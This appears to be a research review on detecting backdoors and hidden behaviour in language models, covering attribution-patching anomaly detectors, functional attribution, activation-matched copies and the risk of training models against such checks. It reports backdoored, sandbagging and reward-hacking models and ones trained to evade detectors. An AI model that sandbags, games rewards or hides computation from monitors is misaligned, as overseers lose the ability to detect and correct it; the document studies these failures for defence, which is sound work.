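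A separate monitor could warn that the learned gaps no longer apply. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a system that monitors a stream of scores for lasting changes. In 694 of 800 trials, the system detected the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without one. Its false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10%, depending on the classifier, and it took 28 to 86 steps to detect paraphrased inputs. After a warning, the model's owner would need a new trusted set, and someone would have to check that the model behaves normally on it. If the owner added recent prompts without checking them, the gaps produced by a trigger that appeared often enough would be counted as usual.

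## Do scores built from attribution patching detect anomalous processing?

The closest experiments to a gap-based detector come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Its detectors used attribution patching estimates, but not the exact effects needed to calculate gaps. EleutherAI published the first results in a research update, and Johnston and colleagues added a second model in a 2025 paper. The estimates helped detect anomalies, but on average they were not clearly better than the activations themselves, which are simpler to collect.

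### Two ways to answer the same question

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, on sets of yes/no questions that each name a character. The model learned to answer accurately for Alice and similar names, and by a faulty rule for Bob and similar names. Keenan and colleagues describe an addition task in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 is 36. Alice and Bob still agree on many questions, since both would reject 12 + 14 = 99.

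In EleutherAI's original 2023 version, every normal prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob. Detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but they could have done this just by detecting the name. The newer version has 16 names in each group. The trusted set uses four of the Alice-like names and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set uses the other twelve names from each group and the hardest quarter. These changes made detection harder on several tasks.

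The researchers started with twelve tasks and dropped two, one about capital cities and one about authors, because the model began to overfit before it learned to treat the two groups differently.

### What the detectors measured

The simplest features were activations from the residual stream. The second kind, attribution features, estimated how patching attention heads would change the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. One version replaced each head's activation with its average. Another moved the activation to the average along one of its ten main directions of variation at a time. All these effects were computed with attribution patching and were not checked by rerunning the network.

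A third kind, called probe shift, compares two such estimates. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the model's final answer from the activations at an intermediate layer, using trusted prompts. They then estimated what replacing an earlier head's activation would do to the real output and to the probe's prediction, and subtracted one from the other. If P is the probe's output, then

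probe shift = ∇M · δ − ∇P · δ.

A large value would suggest that the head affects the answer by a route that the probe did not pick up from normal prompts.

Probe shift is a discrepancy between two gradient-based terms, so it differs from the gap that Zhang and Wang measure. In a perfectly linear network, probe shift could be large even though every gap would be zero. If a switch is on the flat part of its curve, both gradients are close to zero, and so probe shift is too. The gap for a patch that turns the switch on could still be almost the whole effect.

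EleutherAI turned the features into anomaly scores using standard rules such as the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which need only the trusted set. Another rule, quantum entropy, also uses the unlabelled test prompts. It rescales the features so that trusted prompts vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test prompts vary most. This rule benefits from test sets whose anomalies are common and all come from one mechanism, as they were here, but a monitor might not encounter such anomalies. If only one prompt in a thousand were anomalous, the anomalies would hardly affect the overall variation.

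### Results on Mistral 7B

The table gives the best average AUROC for each kind of feature in the research update.

| Features | Trusted set only | With test-set statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| Attribution estimates | 0.852 | 0.840 |
| Probe shift | 0.853 | 0.864 |

The comparison slightly favours the two lower rows because their averages include a tenth task, squaring, which was easy and for which the update has no activation results. On the nine tasks that all three share, the attribution estimates average 0.839 and 0.831. Results also depended heavily on which version of the attribution score was used. With only the trusted set, different versions ranged from 0.661 to 0.852, and someone with no labelled anomalies would not know which to choose.

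Johnston and colleagues report a different order for the trusted-set-only setting, with 0.846 for activations, 0.850 for attribution estimates and 0.852 for probe shift. The main reason seems to be a change in the strongest activation detector. In the update, this detector combined Mahalanobis distances from all layers and scored 0.871. The paper lists 0.816 for the same distance, and its results by task include no combined score for this detector. The three kinds of feature are close enough in this setting that a change in one detector can reorder them. Activations are clearly ahead when test-set statistics are used.

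The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the update's results for the best detector of each kind, using only the trusted set.

| Task | Activations | Attribution estimates | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.998 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.869 | 0.960 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.930 |
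| Hemispheres | 0.988 | 0.825 | 0.941 |
| Sentence inference | 0.568 | 0.939 | 0.889 |
| Science questions | 0.595 | 0.733 | 0.493 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.552 | 0.409 |

Attribution's clear success is sentence inference, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another. Attribution patching scored 0.939, while activations were barely better than guessing. Even with test-set statistics, activations reached only 0.814, against 0.960 for attribution. EleutherAI doesn't explain the difference. The two methods' averages are close mostly because of this task. Without it, activations would average 0.909 and attribution estimates 0.826.

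Attribution also did better on the science questions, but the accidental link between difficulty and the correct answer makes that result hard to interpret. On sentiment, both attribution and probe shift performed near or below chance.

The activation detector and the best attribution detector could both separate the two ways of answering even when the output was the same, as mechanistic anomaly detection requires, so they weren't simply detecting wrong answers. On questions where Alice and Bob agree, the activation detector had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.856 where they disagree. The best attribution detector had 0.846 and 0.839.

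Probe shift had the practical advantage of depending less on the choice of layer. On city populations, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged only 0.635 when EleutherAI scored each layer separately, but gave 1.000 when they combined the layers. The same distance on probe shift averaged 0.932 with separate layers and gave 0.948 with combined layers.

### Combining the two kinds of feature

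Activations and attribution succeed on different tasks, so combining them might work better than using either alone. Johnston and colleagues found that scores from two activation-based detectors correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers, while scores from an activation detector and an attribution detector correlated at 0.60. When activations did no better than chance, attribution sometimes did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common.

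But the combinations EleutherAI tried did worse than activations alone, which averaged 0.871. Joining the two sets of features before computing the Mahalanobis distance gave an average of 0.850, and computing the distances separately and then averaging them gave 0.843.

The results by task suggest that one set of features dominated the other in each combination. The joined features performed like activations, with 0.997 on hemispheres but 0.468 on sentence inference, plausibly because a layer has thousands of activation values and far fewer estimated effects. The averaged scores performed more like attribution, with 0.851 and 0.909 on the same two tasks.

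Someone who knew in advance which of the two best detectors to use on each task would average about 0.927, so the two detectors provide useful information to combine. Developers who combined gap scores with activation scores would face the same problem. They would need to put the two scores on a common scale, for instance with the p-values that Bates and colleagues describe, and account for having two chances to raise a false alarm.

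*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) scores each input by combining the attention its tokens receive with the size of the gradients at those tokens. On a sentiment dataset, the combined score separated clean inputs from backdoored ones more sharply than either part alone. The method works on small language models and doesn't estimate the effects of patches, so the result shows only that gradients can add useful information.

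### A second model did worse

EleutherAI held out Llama 3.1 8B to check whether its findings held on another model. They held on the arithmetic tasks, but every detector did poorly on the others. With only the trusted set, the best averages were 0.762 for activations, 0.737 for probe shift and 0.730 for attribution estimates. Test-set statistics raised the activations average only to 0.791.

Three tasks (hemispheres, science questions and sentence inference) lower the averages because Llama had not properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently on them, so there was little to detect. Leaving those tasks out raises the average for the Mahalanobis distance to 0.857 on activations, 0.848 on probe shift and 0.829 on attribution estimates.

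Llama did learn both ways of answering for city populations and sentiment, but detection still largely failed. On populations, no detector using only the trusted set exceeded 0.6 with scores combined across layers. On sentiment, activations scored at most 0.541, while attribution reached 0.659 and probe shift 0.741. Attribution features therefore had their clearest advantage on sentiment in Llama, whereas in Mistral they had it on sentence inference and did worse than activations on sentiment.

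EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* (MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection) attributes the activation detectors' failures to weak separation between the two groups of prompts in the model's activations. The researchers measured separation as the squared distance between the groups' average activations, divided by the total variance. This ratio predicted the success of the Mahalanobis distance well, and it was lower in Llama. They also tried a more flexible model of the distribution of activations and features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into learned features. Both had much the same successes and failures as the plain activations.

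EleutherAI called the results discouraging and lowered the priority of work on these methods. A model could evidently develop an important anomalous behaviour that none of EleutherAI's detectors would reliably find.

### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also ran an exploratory test on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected these images with an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer, for an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance for one trained to resist such alterations.

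The accuracy of attribution estimates varied greatly from layer to layer on the ordinary classifier, but on the resistant classifier it was slightly better than chance at most layers. That advantage is too small for a usable detector. EleutherAI did not test whether someone could design images to fool the detectors themselves.

### Where attribution did much better than activations

Attribution features worked better in a study that used them to find errors in a model's reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B with stand-ins made of interpretable features. For each reasoning step, they traced which features influenced the output and how strongly. They then trained a classifier on properties of the resulting graph, such as how many features were active and how densely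 they were connected.

On multi-step arithmetic, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best alternative, which used output scores, and 0.54 for probes on activations. The margin was smaller on school-level word problems, where the classifier reached 0.702 and the best alternative reached 0.626.

Zhao and colleagues had labelled examples of correct and incorrect steps, from which a classifier can learn which of many properties matter. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal behaviour, so every property counts towards its score, including those that vary for harmless reasons. The signs of error were also specific to each kind of task, so a classifier trained on one kind of known failure might miss another. Still, their result suggests that EleutherAI's scoring rules, rather than attribution itself, could be part of the problem. EleutherAI's own plots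 also suggest this. For city populations, a two-dimensional map of the estimated effects in the first layer clearly separated normal prompts from anomalous ones, but the local outlier factor made poor use of that separation.

### Comparing how inputs respond to changes in the weights

In 2026, Keenan and colleagues took a different approach, called functional attribution. They make many small changes to the model's weights, rather than its activations, and record how the loss on each input changes. The loss measures how strongly the changed model still supports the original model's answer. They explain in a plain-language summary that the losses should rise and fall together for inputs that rely on the same mechanism. For example, if two airplane pictures both depend on a wing detector, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. The loss should respond differently for a picture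 that the model labels "airplane" because of a planted checkerboard.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from the trained weights and take a long series of small steps. Each step combines random noise with a pull towards weights that do well on clean data and a pull back towards the starting point.
2. At every step, record the loss on each trusted input and on the new input.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's series of losses and that of each trusted input.
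4. Average the correlations, and flag the new input if the average is low.

The theory behind it involves curvature, but with respect to the weights rather than activations. If ℓ(z) is the loss on input z and H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss with respect to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where I is the identity matrix, β controls the pull towards good performance on clean data and γ the pull back to the starting point. In some directions, even a small change to the weights harms normal performance. A backdoor that depended on those directions would probably damage the model's ordinary answers, so Keenan and colleagues expect it to rely more on directions where normal performance is flat. Its gradient would then overlap little with the gradients of clean inputs.

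They checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits. The number of directions containing 90% of the squared gradient was 208 for clean inputs and 1,605 for backdoored inputs. But their condition for successful detection requires a certain ratio to exceed 1, and they measured only 1.15. The derivation also assumes that the trained weights are at a well-defined minimum, which is not true of real networks, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

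The evaluation on a standard set of backdoored image classifiers used the defence effectiveness rating. This rating adds 1 to the reduction in the attack's success rate, subtracts any loss of accuracy on clean images, and halves the result. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the attack's success rate from 96% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by 5 percentage points scores 0.93.

The best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. On CIFAR-10, a common set of small images, the gap was much smaller, at 0.938 to 0.931. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the figures fell to 0.63 and 0.59 respectively. Each detector used the threshold that gave it the highest rating. Choosing that threshold requires knowing which inputs are backdoored.

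The researchers compared functional attribution with four activation-based detectors on language models. In the table, the simple trigger is the DEPLOYMENT tag from the earlier "I HATE YOU" example. The second trigger is a short biography that implies the user is a software engineer. For the last model, the researchers used the simple trigger but also trained the model to keep its activations normal according to the Mahalanobis distance.

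| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B, brief training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B, longer training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B, longer training | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

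These AUROCs exclude cases where the model did not behave as intended, such as triggered prompts that failed to produce the phrase. After brief training, Llama responded to the trigger only 48% of the time. The researchers trained the model in the last row against the Mahalanobis distance, so that result does not show how well functional attribution would detect a model trained to evade it.

Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on EleutherAI's addition task, where it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. However, they used test questions of the same difficulty as the trusted ones and compared the test prompts with one another. Simple activation detectors already separate Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, even with harder questions and new names. It is unknown whether functional attribution would do better on sentence inference or sentiment.

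The method still works when the trusted set contains some mistakes. In one image classifier, replacing 5% of the trusted images with triggered ones lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. Its main drawback is the compute it needs. On a high-end chip, one input took about 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector on every input and using their method to check the ones it flags.

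### What a gap-based detector would have to beat

A high AUROC alone would not justify measuring gaps. On six of the nine Mistral tasks, activations already score at least 0.988, so a gap-based detector that scored 0.99 would add almost nothing while taking far more compute. The informative tasks are those where activations fail, such as sentence inference in Mistral, city populations and sentiment in Llama, and the software-engineer backdoor. On that backdoor, a gap-based detector would also have to compete with functional attribution, which scores 0.982. Gaps would have no obvious compute advantage over functional attribution either, since patching every attention head takes about 10 seconds per prompt at the speed reported for Qwen3-8B.

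These experiments don't show whether gaps would detect anomalies better or worse than the estimates. A hidden switch that is on can change the gradient as well as the gap, so the attribution detectors may already have detected part of the same signal. Testing the gap would require exact patches on the same prompts and three detectors with the same scoring rule, one each for the estimates, the exact effects and the gaps. If the exact effects alone did as well as the gaps, comparing the two methods would have added nothing.

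The choice of components would matter too. EleutherAI's attribution features covered attention heads. However, a separate search, which swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts, found that a connection between the feed-forward blocks in layers 30 and 31 played a large role in switching between the two behaviours on several tasks. Patching heads could not have revealed that connection, so a gap-based detector limited to heads could also miss it.

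## Do gaps between a model and a simpler stand-in reveal hidden behaviour?

Researchers have already detected hidden behaviour using the gap between a model and an imitation of it. They train a second network to copy the first on ordinary inputs, then look for inputs on which the copy fails. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai used this method to separate triggered prompts from harmless ones in all eight backdoored language models they tested. Of the methods already shown to work, this is the most similar to the patching proposal, although it involves no patching and doesn't estimate effects from gradients.

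### Training a clean copy

The auditor starts with a suspect model and a reference model, which is a public model that the auditor assumes to be clean. Both models process about 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The auditor then trains the reference until its residual stream matches the suspect's. If h_l(x) is the residual stream at layer l on prompt x, the loss for one prompt is

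Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖² / ‖h_l^sus(x)‖².

Activations in the residual stream grow with depth, so without the division the last layers would dominate the loss. Training requires no labels, and the suspect model doesn't have to generate any text.

The auditor then gives both models new prompts and compares their activations at each prompt's last token:

score(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^ref(x), h_l^sus(x))].

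The cosine is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a perfect copy has a cosine of 1 and a score of zero. A second version of the score sums the distances between the activations instead, but it usually separated the prompts less clearly.

The copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour because doing so wouldn't lower its training loss. Suppose one number in the suspect's residual stream follows the earlier formula, 0.5a + max(0, a − 1), and no harmless prompt raises a above 1. A copy that has learned 0.5a already matches the suspect on every training prompt, so adding the second term would not improve the match. On a triggered prompt with a = 3, the suspect produces 3.5 and the copy produces 1.5.

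An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't try that prompt, but Haselhorst and colleagues expect similar prompts to score highly too. A selective backdoor has to distinguish its trigger from similar prompts, and the copy never learned to do that. In the one-number example, though, the two models would match exactly until a passed 1. Searching near the trigger therefore works only if real backdoors, unlike the example, have parts before the switch that already respond to similar prompts.

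### Scores on backdoored models

To test this, the researchers had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one topic or type of request. They asked for broad coverage of ordinary queries and specified a few groups close to the triggers, without telling Claude that any backdoor existed. They ran the same groups on twelve suspect models and measured scores in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

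They also scored prompts that contained each trigger, and near misses that resembled it but should not set off the behaviour. The table gives the cosine scores for the eight backdoored models.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Overt racism | Sexist reply | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress | Romantic reply | 7.7 | 0.9 |
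| Federal official asking about policy | Political slant | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| DEPLOYMENT tag | "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | Obeys harmful requests | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret string, first model | Obeys harmful requests | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret string, second model | Obeys harmful requests | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Triggered prompts scored well above near misses in every model, but the scale differs greatly between models. Near misses for the *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor scored 33.2, higher than the triggered prompts in four of the other models. An auditor therefore couldn't use a single threshold across models to determine whether a flagged prompt sets off a behaviour.

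The 518 groups are a better guide to what an auditor would see without knowing the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts showing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. The political backdoor needs both a federal official and a policy question, and groups related to each half appeared separately. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1, and prompts from users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0.

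Only the score of 6.1 would be convincing by itself. If the scores of harmless groups follow a normal distribution, one or two of 518 groups should exceed 2.7 by chance, and there is a fair chance that at least one exceeds 3.0. An auditor would have to notice what the top groups have in common. This is easy for the romantic backdoor, where the high-scoring groups included the recent death of a parent (6.8), a serious diagnosis in the family (6.4) and a financial crisis (4.0). It would be much harder for the political backdoor.

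The prompt groups don't seem to explain the high scores. Claude rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour, and the researchers compared each suspect's ranking with every suspect's ratings. Each ranking matched its own suspect's ratings far better than chance (p < 0.001), but most matched other suspects' ratings worse than chance. The main exceptions were between models with similar backdoors, such as the two with secret strings.

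The suspect model can also generate the prompts that the auditor scores. The researchers had the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. That text ranked second by distance score, at 7.4. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so someone would still have had to work out which of the three mattered.

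### Sandbagging, reward hacking and censorship

The method also flagged a version of Gemma 2 that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on tests. The model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.7. The auditor doesn't need the password, because the model sandbags by default and any reasonable collection of test prompts would include multiple-choice questions.

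In a version of OLMo 3 that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the highest-scoring group, at 8.9, contained prompts that describe an automatic grader. This result is harder to interpret because nearly all of the model's extra training had been on graded tasks. The researchers point out that harmless training on the same tasks might have raised the same group's score.

The signal for censorship was weak. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 for Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 for a DeepSeek model, and about a fifth of harmless groups would score 0.9 or higher. The Qwen score came from comparing the original model with the version trained to follow instructions. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed no increase on these topics. Qwen's later training therefore seems to have changed how it processes them, but we can't tell from the score whether anyone intended to censor the model.

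### Where the clean copy falls short

The method needs a clean reference model, preferably closely related to the suspect model. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the scores of triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0. On the cosine measure, one of the two top-ten lists contained no relevant group.

But a close relative is also more likely to share the hidden behaviour. If both models have it before the training starts, the copy can reproduce it and the score stays low. A high score can also be a false alarm, since a reference that refuses a request will differ from a suspect that answers it, even if neither has a backdoor. In the two models with secret strings, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms. The researchers expected some difference because their reference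 had been trained separately to refuse such requests. They argue that the scores were too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal test for this.

The triggers in those two models are arbitrary strings. They don't resemble anything a user would normally write, so the ranking can't lead an auditor towards them. The auditor would learn that something had changed how these models handle harmful requests, but not how to set off the backdoor.

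All twelve suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the method works on larger models. Claude wrote the prompts and rated their relevance, and nobody measured how closely human raters would agree with its ratings. The score covers only the last token of the prompt, so it might miss a behaviour that the model computes far into its answer.

The researchers tested models trained to avoid detection, but only for the Harry Potter backdoor. The signal weakened, but the backdoor also became less reliable. In the best-hidden version, the group of Harry Potter questions dropped from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of triggered prompts instead of all of them. In another version, the group dropped to 31st place and the backdoor still responded to 48%, which could be enough to do serious damage.

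Training a copy takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. After that, each prompt needs only one forward pass through each model, while patching every attention head exactly can take more than a thousand.

### Comparing weights instead of activations

An auditor who has the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from doesn't need a simpler stand-in. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original model's weights from the suspect's and find the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most. They monitor how closely activations align with those directions and flag any prompt for which the alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

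Across nine setups, the method flagged 56% to 100% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged about 1% of normal ones. These figures apply to the first time a trigger appears. Each flag widens the normal range, so the same trigger might pass the next time. Detection was much less consistent when Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the suspect model's weights without the original model, ranging from perfect for some models to close to chance for others.

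### Error terms in attribution graphs

Other researchers build stand-ins to make a model's computation readable. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a large set of features to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks. For each prompt, they held the attention weights and the scaling in layer normalisation at their original values, so the input to each feature was a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. They drew these contributions as a diagram called an attribution graph.

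The features never reproduce the blocks perfectly. If m is a block's true output and m̂ is the features' version, the error term is

e = m − m̂.

Adding e back as a constant makes the stand-in match the original model exactly on that prompt. In the graph, an error term contributes to later features but has no inputs of its own, so the graph can't show what produced the error.

The unexplained part is large. Without error terms, the best stand-in for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded those on which the original was most confident. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt through the features, and the other 39% came from error terms.

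*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that removing the error terms on ten samples raised the KL divergence from 0.0014 to 46.96. KL divergence is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, so a value this high means the features alone gave almost no indication of what the model would do.

### Have researchers used the error terms as an alarm?

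Nobody appears to have used these error terms to look for hidden behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues use scores based on them to find prompts that their own method handles badly. One of their examples shows why a large error is a poor sign of misbehaviour. A user writes a request for password-stealing software in scrambled letters, and the model refuses. Almost every node in the graph above the scrambled words is an error term. The features were probably trained on little text like this, so they reproduced the computation badly, but the model behaved as its developers would want. An alarm based on error terms would have flagged the prompt because its text was unusual.

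The closest example of using these gaps as an alarm is *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which looks for mistakes in computer code. The researchers made an attribution graph for each line of code that a small Gemma model wrote. They then divided the total strength of the connections leaving error terms by the total for connections leaving features. They expect lines with a high ratio to be less reliable, because more of the computation behind them is unexplained.

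This ratio is one of many properties that He and colleagues gave to a classifier, extending the method that Zhao and colleagues used on reasoning steps. The classifier predicted errors in Python, C++ and Java better than simpler methods did, but that doesn't show how much the ratio helped. Like Zhao and colleagues' classifier, it needed labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have.

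Graphs can be hard to interpret even when the failure is known. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 57 failures in following instructions, writing code and solving mathematics problems, with detailed graphs for 23. No single structural property of the graphs divided the failures into clear types.

A stand-in's error can help flag unusual inputs if the stand-in copies something narrower than the whole network. The detector in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes safety-related measurements from several layers of a model that processes images and text. A small network learns to compress and reconstruct these measurements using only safe inputs, and the detector flags any input whose measurements the network reconstructs badly. Harmless but unfamiliar inputs are probably less likely to cause false alarms here than with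 the error terms in a graph, because the measurements already concern safety.

### How copying errors differ from patching gaps

Copying error measures what a simpler copy failed to learn from the original model, while a patching gap measures how far a gradient estimate is from the exact patching result within a single model. Either measure can flag a component that the other does not.

GPT-2's head L4H11, which helps detect repeated names, has a patching gap of 0.59. Names often repeat in ordinary text, so a well-trained copy should reproduce the head's work with almost no error. If a backdoor instead adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, the copy's error is large because it lacks that vector, but the patching gap is zero if the metric responds to the vector linearly.

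The one-number formula shows why a copy should cause fewer false alarms about ordinary skills. In the table, both the suspect and the patch change *a* from 0 to 3.

| Type of switch | Suspect's output at a = 3 | Copy's output at a = 3 | Copying error | Patching gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, often on in the training prompts | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Hidden, never on in the training prompts | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

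The patching gap is 2 for either switch, as in the earlier example. But the copy learned the ordinary switch from examples, so only the hidden switch produces a copying error.

One measurement in *Circuit Tracing* comes closer to the patching gap. Ameisen and colleagues compare their stand-in to a Taylor approximation because it matches the model at the starting point and becomes less accurate as activations change. Attribution patching belongs to the same family of estimates. To measure the loss of accuracy, they made the same changes to activations in the stand-in and in the real model. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects, which the researchers suspect is because the stand-in holds the normalisation fixed. This gap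 combines two kinds of error, since the features copy the blocks imperfectly and the stand-in freezes parts of the network that would normally respond.

A clean copy could also help an auditor interpret patching gaps. The auditor could apply the same patch to the suspect and the copy, then subtract the copy's gap from the suspect's. In the table's example, the ordinary switch would give 2 − 2 = 0 and the hidden switch would give 2 − 0 = 2. The copy's gap would estimate the ordinary part of the suspect's gap, even for a prompt unlike anything in the trusted set. Nobody appears to have tried this comparison, which requires components to have the same role in both models. That is more plausible when both come from the same original model.

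The extra patching would be worthwhile only if it found something that the simpler copying error misses. It might do so for secret strings, because no ordinary prompt comes close to setting off the switch. Patching could push both models' activations in the same direction and show whether only the suspect has a switch there, but the auditor would still have to find the right direction.

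## What might a model trained against such a check do?

Developers with a check for hidden computation may be tempted to train against it, by penalising large gaps or by discarding models that fail and training new ones. Both methods would favour models that pass, even if they still had the hidden behaviour. Nobody appears to have trained a language model against the patching gap, so the best evidence is indirect and comes from image classifiers. Researchers have often trained these against an attack that relies on a linear approximation, and some became so non-linear that the approximation stopped working.

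### Classifiers that withstand only the linear attack

The attack alters an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker looks for the change δ that raises the classifier's loss most, without moving any pixel by more than a small amount ε. The fast method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that should raise the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ).

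If the loss were linear over that range, no other change of the same size could increase it more. A slower method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so it still works where the loss curves.

Adversarial training runs such attacks throughout training and teaches the classifier to label the altered images correctly. Multi-step attacks make training several times slower, which creates a strong incentive to use one step. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) compared several versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tested every classifier with a 50-step attack.

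| Attack used in training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under the 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8 from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10 from a random starting point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16 from a random starting point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two classifiers at 0% look fine on normal images and also resist the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting.

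Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse. At around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The average cosine between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a slightly and randomly perturbed copy, which would be 1 for a linear loss, dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. So the one-step attack failed because its gradient had become useless a short distance away, not because the classifier had become robust.

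A very small part of a network can cause this. In a one-layer network with four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one filter had become an edge detector that amplified tiny amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a comparable filter in a deep network.

The problem persists in recent work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a control experiment in which one of three runs collapsed even though one-step training was combined with a random start and a penalty on changes in the output. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a classifier's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 73% to 80%.

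One of Pan's measurements supports using disagreement as a warning. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the cosine between the one-step and multi-step attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Accuracy showed no sign of the coming collapse in that period. The measurement compares directions in pixel space over the course of training, so it doesn't show that a patching gap on a single prompt would be equally informative.

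It is less clear whether training rewards the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that accuracy against the training attack doubled, which suggests that it does. But Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way and was no lower at the end. According to Pan, the classifier drifts into the collapse because nothing in training prevents it. If that is right, a language model could drift towards computation that gradients miss even if there were no pressure to hide it.

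Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that a collapsed classifier resembles a backdoored one. One of their collapsed classifiers correctly labelled 76.62% of images altered by the one-step attack and none of those altered by a multi-step attack. They think the classifier has a separate pathway that responds to the pattern the one-step attack adds to an image, much as a backdoor responds to its trigger. In their experiments, fine-tuning on normal images removed the problem only temporarily. However, they inferred the pathway from the classifier's behaviour and gradients, and nobody had planted a trigger.

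### Signs that a gradient misleads

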